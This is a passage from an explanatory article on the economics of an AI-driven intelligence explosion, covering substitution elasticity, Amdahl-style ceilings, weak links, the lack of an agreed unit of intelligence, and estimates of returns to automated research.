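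*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this to a whole laboratory by combining the output of all research tasks with a constant-elasticity formula. The formula raises each task's output to the power (σ − 1)/σ, averages the results, and then reverses the power to get total research output. When σ is below 1, the power is negative, so a task with an enormous output contributes almost nothing to the average, while a task with little output contributes a lot. At σ = 0.5, the formula is the harmonic mean. Two equally important tasks with outputs of 1 and 10 then give a total of 1.8, and raising the 10 to infinity increases the total only to 2.

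Now suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited. The most research the laboratory can produce, as a multiple of what its people would produce alone, is:

ceiling = (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Two effects set the ceiling. People no longer have to spend time on the automated tasks, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − α) times as much human labour. The unlimited output of the automated tasks also partly substitutes for the output of the tasks that still need people. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the first effect is a factor of 10. At σ = 0 there is no second effect, so the ceiling is 10, which is Amdahl's limit. At σ = 0.5 the second effect is another factor of 10, which raises the ceiling to 100. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for AI research, the ceiling is about 366.

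At σ = 1 there is no ceiling. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) uses this value in its model of corporate research, so unlimited AI labour produces unlimited research in the model even if people must do most of the tasks. The choice of σ therefore determines whether a model of automated research can have a human bottleneck, before its builders look at any data about AI.

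AI labour is not unlimited, however, and the ceiling can be far away. The same constant-elasticity formula gives a general version of Amdahl's law for a finite speedup:

speedup = ((1 − p) + p · s^(σ−1))^(−1/(1−σ))

Setting σ to 0 gives the original law. The next table applies the general version to a project where AI speeds up 95 percent of the work.

| Speedup of the 95 percent | σ = 0 (Amdahl) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
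|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 32 | 48 | 56 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 72 | 400 | about 2,170 |

When AI does its part of the work ten times faster, σ hardly affects the overall speedup. But when the automated work takes no time, the speedup at the highest σ in the table is more than 100 times the speedup at the lowest. Data from a period of modest speedups will therefore be of little use for predicting how much human tasks will limit research later.

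The bottom row also relies on σ staying the same however lopsided the mix becomes, which is convenient to assume but not very likely. The largest numbers in the table are therefore the least reliable. Trying twenty versions of a method can make up for a poorly considered choice, but this probably stops working at the scale of twenty million versions and a million poorly considered choices.

If researchers duplicate one another's work, AI progress speeds up by less than research output does, so even a correct ceiling on output would overstate the gain in progress. If λ, the exponent that adjusts for duplicated effort, is 0.5, output has to rise 400-fold for progress to go 20 times faster. All these limits apply when humans do a fixed share of the tasks, so they would rise if AI kept taking over more of them.

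### Weak links in the wider economy

Economists who study growth have made the same argument about whole economies. Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back all the others weak links. His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of computers that can invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. The idea builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) explains that Kremer drew partly on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because a rubber seal called an O-ring had become brittle in the cold.

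Weak links also come to account for most of the cost. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago, while almost everything else now takes far less labour to make, so concerts have become relatively expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Similarly, in the research project with a 5 percent human share, people's part grows to 84 percent of the time even though nobody works more slowly. Making the other tasks even cheaper then saves little, because they account for so little of the remaining cost.

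Computers may already show this pattern. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US private business income that goes to computers and other information technology rose to about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Businesses use vastly more computing than before, but its price has fallen faster than its use has grown. We would expect this if σ were below 1, because the extra computing could not replace enough of the other inputs.

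Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) brought weak links into the debate about AI and growth. In their model, machines take over tasks at a pace the model takes as given, and the remaining tasks may constrain growth. But they note that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti also let new ideas speed up automation, which in turn speeds up the search for new ideas. They set σ at 0.3.

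Their reading of history suggests that growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) has depended mostly on automating more tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 and only improved the machines for tasks already automated, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If AI research works the same way, a laboratory would gain much more from automating another task than from improving AI at tasks it already does.

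The 87 percent figure is fragile, though, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to tell them which tasks businesses had automated in each decade. They also estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was only half of what ChatGPT reported, this minimum falls to 0.1 points, leaving almost no evidence for their account. They describe the paper as preliminary.

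Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI did a fixed set of tasks with unlimited productivity. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited productivity in software would raise gross domestic product (GDP) by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5, and by less at σ = 0.3. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise GDP by 18 percent at σ = 0.3.

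These gains are small partly because, in this calculation, people whose work AI takes over do not move to the remaining tasks. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones writes that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the links are equally important and σ is 0.3, output rises to 2.3 times its original level when the people at the other three links carry on as before. If everyone from the 17 links moves to those three and works as well as the people already there, output rises to 15 times its original level.

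Amdahl's limit also depends on people moving to the remaining work. At σ = 0, a laboratory that automated 95 percent of its work would gain nothing if the people it freed could not help with the other 5 percent. Real laboratories probably fall between the extremes where all of the freed people can help and where none can. An engineer who no longer writes code can check results, but may be worse at choosing research directions than the few people who already do it. Working out the limit therefore requires knowing both the share of tasks that need a human and how many people can do them.

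In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates slowly if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. It rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at constant growth. In a second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, or 13 percent in the newer slides. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If people must do 3 percent of tasks forever, growth eventually falls back to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work.

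Jones and Tonetti therefore claim only that weak links delay an explosion until AI has removed the last of them. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay concludes from it, on the blog Conversable Economist, that AI's effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two. That is true of the first scenario but hardly of the second, in which growth reaches several times its historical rate within about fifteen years.

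In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint. Disagreement about the pace of automation also matters. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, because he or she expects automation to happen earlier than Jones considers.

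The evidence for σ = 0.3 comes mostly from studies of how easily businesses across the economy replace labour with capital. Jones and Tonetti cite a review whose average estimate is 0.3, and newer papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ between tasks, because businesses can also respond by changing which tasks they automate. None of these studies measures σ in AI research. The estimate of 0.25 by Demirer and colleagues comes closer, but it is about making and releasing software, not how research tasks combine.

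AI research also depends on different tasks from the wider economy. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that will probably need people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. An AI laboratory can improve its algorithms without doing any of these. It has its own weak links, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing, but AI could remove them long before it removes those in the wider economy.

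## Why intelligence has no agreed unit

A speedup compares two lengths of time, so nobody has to measure intelligence to say that AI makes a project five times faster. Arguments for an intelligence explosion often include claims that future systems will be 10 percent, or thousands of times, more intelligent than earlier ones. Such claims need a unit of intelligence, but researchers have not agreed on one.

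Philosophers noticed the problem early. Chalmers argues that human-level AI would lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than people, and then to AI++, which is far more intelligent. A post about one of his talks on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) objected that telling the three apart requires a quantitative measure of intelligence. The objection is half right, because telling AI+ from human-level AI requires knowing only which is more intelligent. Telling AI++ from AI+ also requires knowing by how much.

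### Rankings, equal steps and a true zero

A ranking, such as the finishing order of a race, shows who beat whom but not by how much. A thermometer gives more information because its steps are equal, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the rise from 20 to 30. But zero on this scale is the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50. Length has a true zero, so a plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

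"Twice as intelligent" and "10 percent more intelligent", the step between generations in Chalmers's example, make sense only on a scale like length. "Accelerating" requires only a scale with equal steps, because it compares the size of this year's gain with last year's.

The choice of scale matters even in chess, where skill is measured by the Elo rating. A player who is 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. The rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A program rated 3,600 has twice the rating of an amateur rated 1,800, but about 32,000 times the strength. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that some papers describe chess programs as improving only linearly, although the same progress is exponential when measured by strength. Both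 descriptions are accurate because the first uses ratings and the second uses strength.

For intelligence in general, researchers don't even agree on how to rank systems. A ranking requires deciding how much programming should count compared with, say, writing. Some researchers also reject adding up skills. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* discusses the view of François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently. By that definition, a system that passes more tests could rank below one that passes fewer but needed much less training.

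### What a change of scale does to a growth curve

Suppose a measure of AI capability, A, follows the formula A = 1/(1 − t), where t is time in years. A reaches infinity after one year. A second measure, B = 1 − 1/A, goes up whenever A does, so it ranks all systems in the same order. But B equals t, so it rises in a straight line.

| Time t | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
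| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 |

Both measures could describe something real. If B is the share of tasks that a system gets right, then A is the average number of tasks per failure. A system whose success rate climbs steadily from 0 to 100 percent over a year passes through one failure in every 2 tasks, one in 10 and one in 100 before it stops failing. A is then infinite, but all that has happened is that the system has become fully reliable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a similar example and compares it to a case from physics. Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates.

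A change of scale can also turn shrinking gains into growing ones. In Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, each machine closes roughly half of the remaining gap to a ceiling. If we instead score each machine as 1 divided by its remaining gap, the score nearly doubles with every generation and has no upper limit, even though the machines and their order are the same. The proportionality thesis is therefore neither true nor false until someone chooses the scales.

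Chalmers tried to make his argument independent of any measure of general intelligence. It can use any capacity that is linked to something people care about and that amplifies itself, meaning that an increase in the capacity brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. This avoids the dispute over what intelligence is, but judging whether an increase is proportionate still requires a scale for the capacity.

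Any record of continuous improvement becomes a straight line on some scale. For example, one could score each AI system by the month in which an AI first reached its level. The best score would then rise by one point a month, however large or small the improvements were. This scale would be useless for most purposes, but it ranks systems correctly. A ranking alone therefore cannot show that progress is exponential or accelerating, or that returns are diminishing. Such claims require a reason to prefer one scale over the others.

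### Claims that hold on every scale

The choice of scale doesn't change how systems rank or when one overtakes another. If an AI first beat the best human team at some task in March, it did so in March on every scale that ranks the two correctly.

Time saved against a stated baseline is another measure that doesn't depend on how levels of intelligence are numbered. If AI lets people progress ten times faster than they would without it, they reach every level in a tenth of the time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this as a decade of human-only progress each year and notes that it could be dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve never changed. In this unit, progress has accelerated if one year brings two years' worth of unaided progress and a later year brings five. But nobody can observe the baseline, so the AI 2027 forecasters, who used this method, had to guess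 it.

Philosophers and early AI safety researchers mostly used definitions that rely on order and dates. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. In his 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers likewise defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to far above human levels. "Far" is vague, but one can make it precise without a unit, for instance by requiring that no team of people, however large, could match the system.

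In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad describes a more demanding claim that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until they are "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than their creators. Measuring acceleration requires a scale with equal steps, and "orders of magnitude" requires one with a true zero. Without an agreed scale, this version of the hypothesis is undefined rather than false. Those who expect an explosion could instead make the comparative claim that a system will outperform all of humanity. They would lose little, since such a system would matter whatever its score.

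The comparative version doesn't explain why progress would continue. To address that, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed drawing return-on-investment curves. Each side would state how much improvement it expects from investing cognitive work in better AI, and which historical observations would prove it wrong. This was good advice, and much of the later economic work takes a similar approach. But the shape of such a curve depends on how one measures improvement. The vertical axis has to measure a quantity, because if it only ranks systems, the same data can show rising or falling returns.

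### Four candidate measures

Researchers who study the feedback loop have used four main measures, and each counts something other than intelligence itself.

| Measure | What it counts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Computation saved at a fixed level of performance | Does not show whether AI can reach a higher level |
| Researcher-equivalents | Human researchers who would do the same amount of work | Depends on which researchers, and no number of them may be enough |
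| Time horizon | Length of task that an AI completes half the time, in human working time | Covers only certain kinds of task, and can become infinite |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Overall performance on many benchmarks | Has an arbitrary zero, so ratios between scores mean nothing |

Algorithmic efficiency, the best-defined of the four measures, has a true zero, so halving the computation means the same thing in any unit. Even so, its growth rate is uncertain, and no single rate describes it. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates for the whole process of developing a model, one with efficiency growing 3.5 times a year and the other 10 times. They also cite a study of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which efficiency grew 1.5 times a year for small models but 2.5 times for the largest. Efficiency may also do little for some abilities. *The Dynamics of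 Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that even unlimited computation would make current systems good at work whose quality nobody can score automatically.

Time horizons have a true zero too, but doubling the length of a task is not the same as doubling intelligence. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may be much easier, or much harder, than going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks. Requiring an AI to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of 50 shortens the horizon, but Tadepalli notes that the doubling time stays the same, which is a point in the measure's favor. An infinite horizon would mean only that the AI does the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability. It might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity.

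Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. To use the index in equations that multiply and divide, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. On this definition, Opus 4.8 is almost nine million times as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is not a believable comparison of the two models, and Cunningham and colleagues note that such magnitudes depend on how one converts the index.

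The time horizon and the ECI have also grown differently in recent years. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days, or grown about sevenfold each year, according to the METR figures that Tadepalli uses. The ECI has risen roughly in a straight line. It rises by about 4.5 points whenever training computation doubles, and that computation has grown by a fairly steady factor of four to five a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and counts like extra computation, the figures that Cunningham and colleagues give imply a rise of about 17 points a year. The next table shows the cumulative change in each measure.

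| Time passed | Rise in ECI | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17 points | 7 times |
| 2 years | 34 points | 48 times |
| 3 years | 51 points | about 330 times |

The two measures are consistent. The logarithm of the time horizon also rises in a straight line, and each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about six ECI points. Commentators looking at the same models can therefore report either steady or exponential progress, depending on which measure they use.

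A change in the doubling time is more informative. METR's doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was 196 days, so the horizon has grown faster since 2023 than over the long run, and even its logarithm has curved upwards. This is evidence of acceleration if each doubling of the horizon counts as an equal step.

### More copies in place of more intelligence

Many models of an intelligence explosion count workers instead of measuring intelligence. If algorithmic efficiency doubles and the number of chips stays the same, a laboratory can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. Counting copies also gives the scale a true zero. Researcher-equivalents extend the idea by expressing all AI research work as the number of people needed to produce it.

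*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* objects that this describes "an efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, "a labour explosion", since the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode*, had already distinguished an explosion in speed from one in intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* still accepts such models as a kind of lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more productive. This holds only if the copies can do all of the research. If the AI chooses research directions badly, running more copies may just mean exploring more bad directions.

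Tadepalli illustrates the objection with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard equation for research progress adds up all research labour into one quantity, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The students could run far more experiments than Radford, but if none of them would think of the right one, adding more students may not help.

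The substitution can be defended without believing in the crowd of students. When the difference in ability is small, the comparison is reasonable. Suppose that making every researcher slightly better speeds up progress by 1.5 times, and that tripling the number of researchers would do the same. The modeller then records the small improvement as a tripling. After six such improvements, the researchers make progress more than ten times as fast, and the modeller counts them as over 700 times as many people. Perhaps 700 ordinary researchers could not match one such expert, but the modelled speed of progress is still correct, provided that each improvement in ability keeps multiplying that speed by 1.5.

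In this defence, the number of copies is only a bookkeeping device. The model treats better researchers as more researchers and assumes that adding researchers never stops helping, and these two unrealistic assumptions are meant to cancel out. Whether they do depends on whether gains in ability keep their value beyond the human range, and there is no data on that. Such gains might become more valuable, because the most intelligent researcher in the world can easily find ideas that were nearly impossible for anyone before them to find. They might also become less valuable, if progress comes to depend on experiments that take the same time whoever designs them.

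Even for existing models, it is uncertain how many extra copies a gain in ability is worth. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this from a 2023 study of how far laboratories can trade off the computation used to train a model against the computation used to run it. Their figures imply that one ECI point is worth between 16 and 35 percent more computation for running AI researchers. Compounded over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this means that a given amount of computation running Opus 4.8 is worth between 11 and about 120 times as much running Sonnet. They caution that the underlying estimates are out of date and combine two studies with different tasks and models.

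Researchers could test this by giving 120 copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of the six-day projects on which Opus 4.8 agents did all the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues. If no number of copies of the older model could finish the engineering, copies would be a poor unit for measuring even the last two years of progress.

### Ratios of growth rates

Economists who model the loop can reply that they don't need an absolute unit of intelligence, because their conclusions depend only on relative growth rates. In Tadepalli's model, the level of AI technology "has no natural units". The condition for self-sustaining acceleration compares the growth of efficiency, and of the range of tasks AI can do, with the growth of research input. Measuring the level of technology by its square would double its growth rate but leave the ratios unchanged.

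Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about capability, which links efficiency to research output in their loop. They define capability as e to the power of the ECI, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 percent. If they halved the exponent, the same gain would raise capability by only about 3.25 percent, but each percent of capability would raise research output by twice as much. Efficiency would therefore have the same effect on research output, so the absurd factor of nine million doesn't affect their result.

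This is a good answer to the claim that an intelligence explosion is meaningless without a unit of intelligence. But only the middle link of the ratio cancels. We still have to count research input, which is at one end. Tadepalli uses the growth in laboratory staff, which counts every new employee equally. The model avoids exchanging students for Radford across research as a whole, but still allows it within each task, where an AI that does the task outstandingly well counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost. Tadepalli acknowledges this and considers it more acceptable for a single task than for all of research.

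The choice of scale also matters when asking whether capability, rather than efficiency, accelerates. The answer depends on whether each gain in efficiency keeps raising capability by the same percentage. Cunningham and colleagues think it roughly does, because the ECI has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of computation. That conclusion depends on how they define capability. If capability were the ECI score itself, each doubling of computation would add the same 4.5 points, which would be a smaller percentage increase as the score grew.

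They also allow that only narrow capabilities may accelerate, such as the ability to optimise algorithms, while the broader abilities that matter to the economy do not. A ratio above one could show that AI research will cut the cost of training and running AI faster and faster, but it would not show whether the same research will produce AI that can do what no current system can do at any price.

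## Whether a constant speedup compounds

AI may double the pace of research once, or each new system may double it again. Progress can keep accelerating only in the second case, and only if research does not get harder just as quickly.

### What a single doubling is worth

Suppose AI doubles a laboratory's research input but never increases it further. If ideas do not get harder to find (β is zero in the standard equation) and nobody duplicates work (λ is 1), algorithmic efficiency grows twice as fast from then on. A laboratory that used to double its efficiency every year now quadruples it each year, and its lead over a laboratory without AI keeps widening.

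If β is above zero, growth also speeds up at first, but the laboratory then uses up the easier ideas sooner, and growth falls back to its old rate. In the long run, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research input, and a single doubling does not change that rate afterwards. Efficiency only stays 2^(λ/β) times as high as it would have been without the doubling. If λ is 1, this factor is 32 for computer chips, for which Jones gives a β of 0.2, and 1.26 for the American economy, for which he gives a β of 3.

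The gain is like a head start. The doubling gives the laboratory the research input it would otherwise have had some time later, and in the long run it stays ahead by exactly that much time. Tadepalli cites estimates that the staff of leading AI laboratories has grown by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 a year since late 2022, doubling about every ten months. If research input has grown at the same rate, an AI that doubles it once puts the laboratory about ten months ahead permanently. That lead could matter a great deal in a race between companies, but it doesn't make research keep accelerating.

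A constant tenfold increase in research input would not produce a decade of human-only progress every year for long, because the number of human researchers would have grown during that decade. To sustain that pace, a laboratory using AI would also need its research input to grow ten times as fast as it would with human researchers alone.

### Generations that get shorter or longer

Now suppose AI speeds up research more with each new system. A laboratory builds a series of AI systems, with AI doing all the research and the stock of chips fixed. Each system is twice as efficient as the one before, so the laboratory can do research twice as fast with it. The first system takes 12 months. This is the generation time, the calendar time for one round of the feedback. The generation time of the next system depends on how much more work it needs.

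| Work needed for each generation | Generation times in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … | Acceleration, with infinitely many generations in 24 months |
| Doubles each time | 12, 12, 12, 12, … | Exponential growth, with efficiency doubling every year |
| Triples each time | 12, 18, 27, 40.5, … | Slowing progress |
| Stays the same, but no generation takes less than 3 months | 12, 6, 3, 3, … | Acceleration, then exponential growth, with efficiency doubling every 3 months |

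When each generation takes the same amount of work, the generation times add up to 24 months because each generation uses half the remaining time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts that Ray Solomonoff made this argument about computer chips in 1985. If AI supplied the labour that keeps chips improving, every doubling of computing speed would also double the speed of the AI researchers. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and speed would become infinite after four years in total.

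If each AI system doubles the speed of research but its successor takes twice as much work, research gets faster without limit while every generation takes the same time. After ten generations, the laboratory does research about 1,000 times as fast as at the start, but the next system still takes a year. A research speedup can therefore compound while progress stays exponential, so a laboratory that reports faster and faster research has not shown that its AI is improving faster and faster.

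Even when each generation takes three times as much work as the last, the feedback cuts the time for three generations from 12, 36 and 108 months to 12, 18 and 27.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives human population growth as an example of a feedback loop that accelerated for a very long time. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they also found better ways to farm it. Population growth has since slowed, largely because families became smaller, not because food ran out. People stopped turning the extra food into more people, and a feedback loop in AI could weaken in a similar way if laboratories stopped turning better AI into more research.

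### A minimum time and a cap on speed

In the last row of the table, each generation takes at least three months, perhaps because training a model takes that long no matter who designed it (see "Limits that remain when no task needs a human"). Progress accelerates for two generations and then becomes exponential again, with efficiency rising at a steady sixteenfold a year instead of the original twofold.

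A cap on the speed of research can produce the same series. By Amdahl's law, if people must do a quarter of the work, research can go at most four times as fast as without AI. If each generation needs the same amount of work, the generation times are again 12, 6, 3, 3 and 3 months.

The two limits have different effects once research gets harder. The next table shows how many months each generation takes if each needs 50 percent more work than the last.

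| Generation | No limit | 3-month minimum | Research at most 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 15.2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3 | 22.8 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3 | 34.2 |

If each generation takes at least three months, progress stops accelerating but doesn't slow, because AI keeps getting faster and can fit the extra work into the same three months. If a fixed share of the work needs humans, the speedup is capped and nothing makes up for the extra work. Progress then slows after three generations and keeps slowing, unless the laboratory keeps hiring people to do the human-only tasks. These tasks are therefore a more serious obstacle to lasting acceleration than a fixed waiting time. However, the human share could shrink as AI improves, which would raise the cap (see "Whether the human share can shrink fast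 enough").

The columns are identical for the first three generations, so someone who saw only those could not tell which limit applied, or whether there was one.

### The threshold for fully automated research

The example assumed that twice as much research input makes research twice as fast. The standard equation allows for duplicated effort, so the exact condition for acceleration depends on λ as well as β. If AI does all the research, research input equals the number of chips, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses them, A. Putting R = C · A into the equation gives:

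(dA/dt) / A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With the chips fixed, only the last factor changes. Every doubling of efficiency makes research 2^λ times as fast and the next doubling 2^β times as hard, so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Doublings get shorter if λ is greater than β. Economists usually state this as a condition on the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research:

r = λ/β > 1

The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. The input is cumulative because current algorithms build on all earlier research. If cumulative input must triple to double efficiency, as it roughly does in the example where the work triples each time, r is about 0.63. If a 50 percent increase is enough, r is about 1.7.

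Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this threshold to distinguish a software intelligence explosion from what it calls a fizzle. When r is exactly 1, progress is exponential. That value would be a strange coincidence, but Forethought suggests that people might hold progress near the boundary by tightening restrictions when AI improves alarmingly fast and relaxing them when it slows, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

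The threshold determines whether progress accelerates, but not its initial speed. Davidson and colleagues treat the initial speedup from automation as a separate question, and it makes a large practical difference. Forethought calculates what would happen if automated research at first doubled the quality of AI software in one month. If r is 0.7, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but AI software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. When Forethought wrote, it estimated that algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every six months, or quadrupling in a year.

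With r at 3, successive doublings would take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and if nothing intervened, the whole series would fit within about 81 days, however many doublings followed. These figures assume no duplicated effort (λ = 1). With λ at 0.5 and the same r, each doubling would take 79 percent as long as the last instead of 63 percent, so how sharply progress accelerates depends on λ as well as r.

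### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by measuring how much human research has raised efficiency. If efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. The table gives estimates from several fields. Some ranges cover 90 percent of the probability and others 95 percent, so their widths are only roughly comparable.

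| Field | Data | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Gains in playing strength and number of tests run on proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Training efficiency and number of researchers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer vision, newer estimate | Training efficiency and number of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Training efficiency and number of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
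| AI laboratories | Efficiency of running models and number of staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The best data come from chess, because the developers of the open-source program Stockfish estimate how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts these gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount, and compares them with the number of tests that developers ran. The result is just below 1, which Epoch AI considers weak evidence against an explosion, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true value could be above 1.

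For computer vision and three other fields, Epoch AI had only an average growth rate of efficiency over several years. That single figure is enough to calculate r if the equation is right, but not to test whether the equation fits. The estimates of r for these fields are all above 1, but none significantly so.

Most of this work also measures the wrong kind of efficiency. The feedback loop requires growth in how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips, which depends on the computation needed to run a model, whereas the vision data measure the computation needed to train one. Training efficiency matters too, since laboratories can use the savings to train more capable models, but then the threshold need not be exactly 1.

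Tadepalli's estimate, in the last row, is mainly about the cost of running models. Tadepalli finds that efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4, so r is barely above 1. The efficiency figure is very uncertain, and Tadepalli allows for anything between 1.5 and 7.5. In simulations that vary the inputs over their plausible ranges, r exceeds 1 in 56 percent of cases.

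Counting staff as the only research input could make the estimate of r too high or too low. If the computing that laboratories use for experiments has grown faster than their staff, total research input has also grown faster than staff, and r is lower than estimated. But laboratories also use ideas from universities, and if academic research has grown more slowly than the laboratories, including it would raise the estimate.

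Forethought adjusts its estimate of r for gains that the data leave out. It thinks r could be up to twice as high after counting gains that multiply with better training, such as improved prompting and software around the model, and perhaps twice as high again after counting new capabilities, so its best guess is 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers found better algorithms while their supply of chips was growing rapidly, and that supply would not grow rapidly in a software intelligence explosion. Past researchers could also pick the easy improvements at each new scale of computing, and with fixed chips there would be no new scales.

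These corrections are larger than most of the differences between fields, and they are based mostly on judgement. A similar exercise in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the chance of software progress accelerating by itself is about 50 percent, leaving aside regulation and other human constraints. The data probably don't support a stronger conclusion.

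The correction for fixed chips could also be much larger than Forethought assumes. Suppose that 1 percent more thinking, with no extra computing for experiments, raises research input by only a third of a percent. Then λ is in effect a third as large, and even the language-model estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63. The section "Limits that remain when no task needs a human" discusses whether experiments are that important.

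Evidence from other technologies does not settle the question because r varies so widely. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for the chips used in AI, though it warns that these may be too high. For the American economy, Epoch AI reports a published estimate of 0.32 and gets 0.25 when it repeats the analysis. The threshold lies between these extremes, and r for AI software seems to as well.

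A more basic objection is that all these estimates come from periods when research input grew slowly compared with what automation might bring. Economists designed the equation for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Research input in AI laboratories has more than doubled each year, so applying the equation there is already a stretch, and automated research could multiply that input a thousandfold within months.

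The equation gives absurd answers for very large inputs. With λ at 0.5, a trillion times as much research input would make research a million times as fast, so a laboratory could complete a decade of progress in about five minutes. But experiments take time to finish, and researchers often can't begin one idea until they know how another turned out. The equation must therefore fail somewhere between today's laboratories and that one, and nobody knows where. This doesn't show that r is below 1, but it does mean that an estimate from historical data, whether 1.2 or 0.8, is weak evidence about what a thousandfold increase would do.

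Even if r is above 1 when AI takes over the research, it must eventually fall below 1, because there is a physical limit to how much research can improve software that runs on a fixed number of chips. Forethought sees no good reason to expect this limit to be only slightly above human ability. An explosion can go further if r takes longer to fall below 1.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

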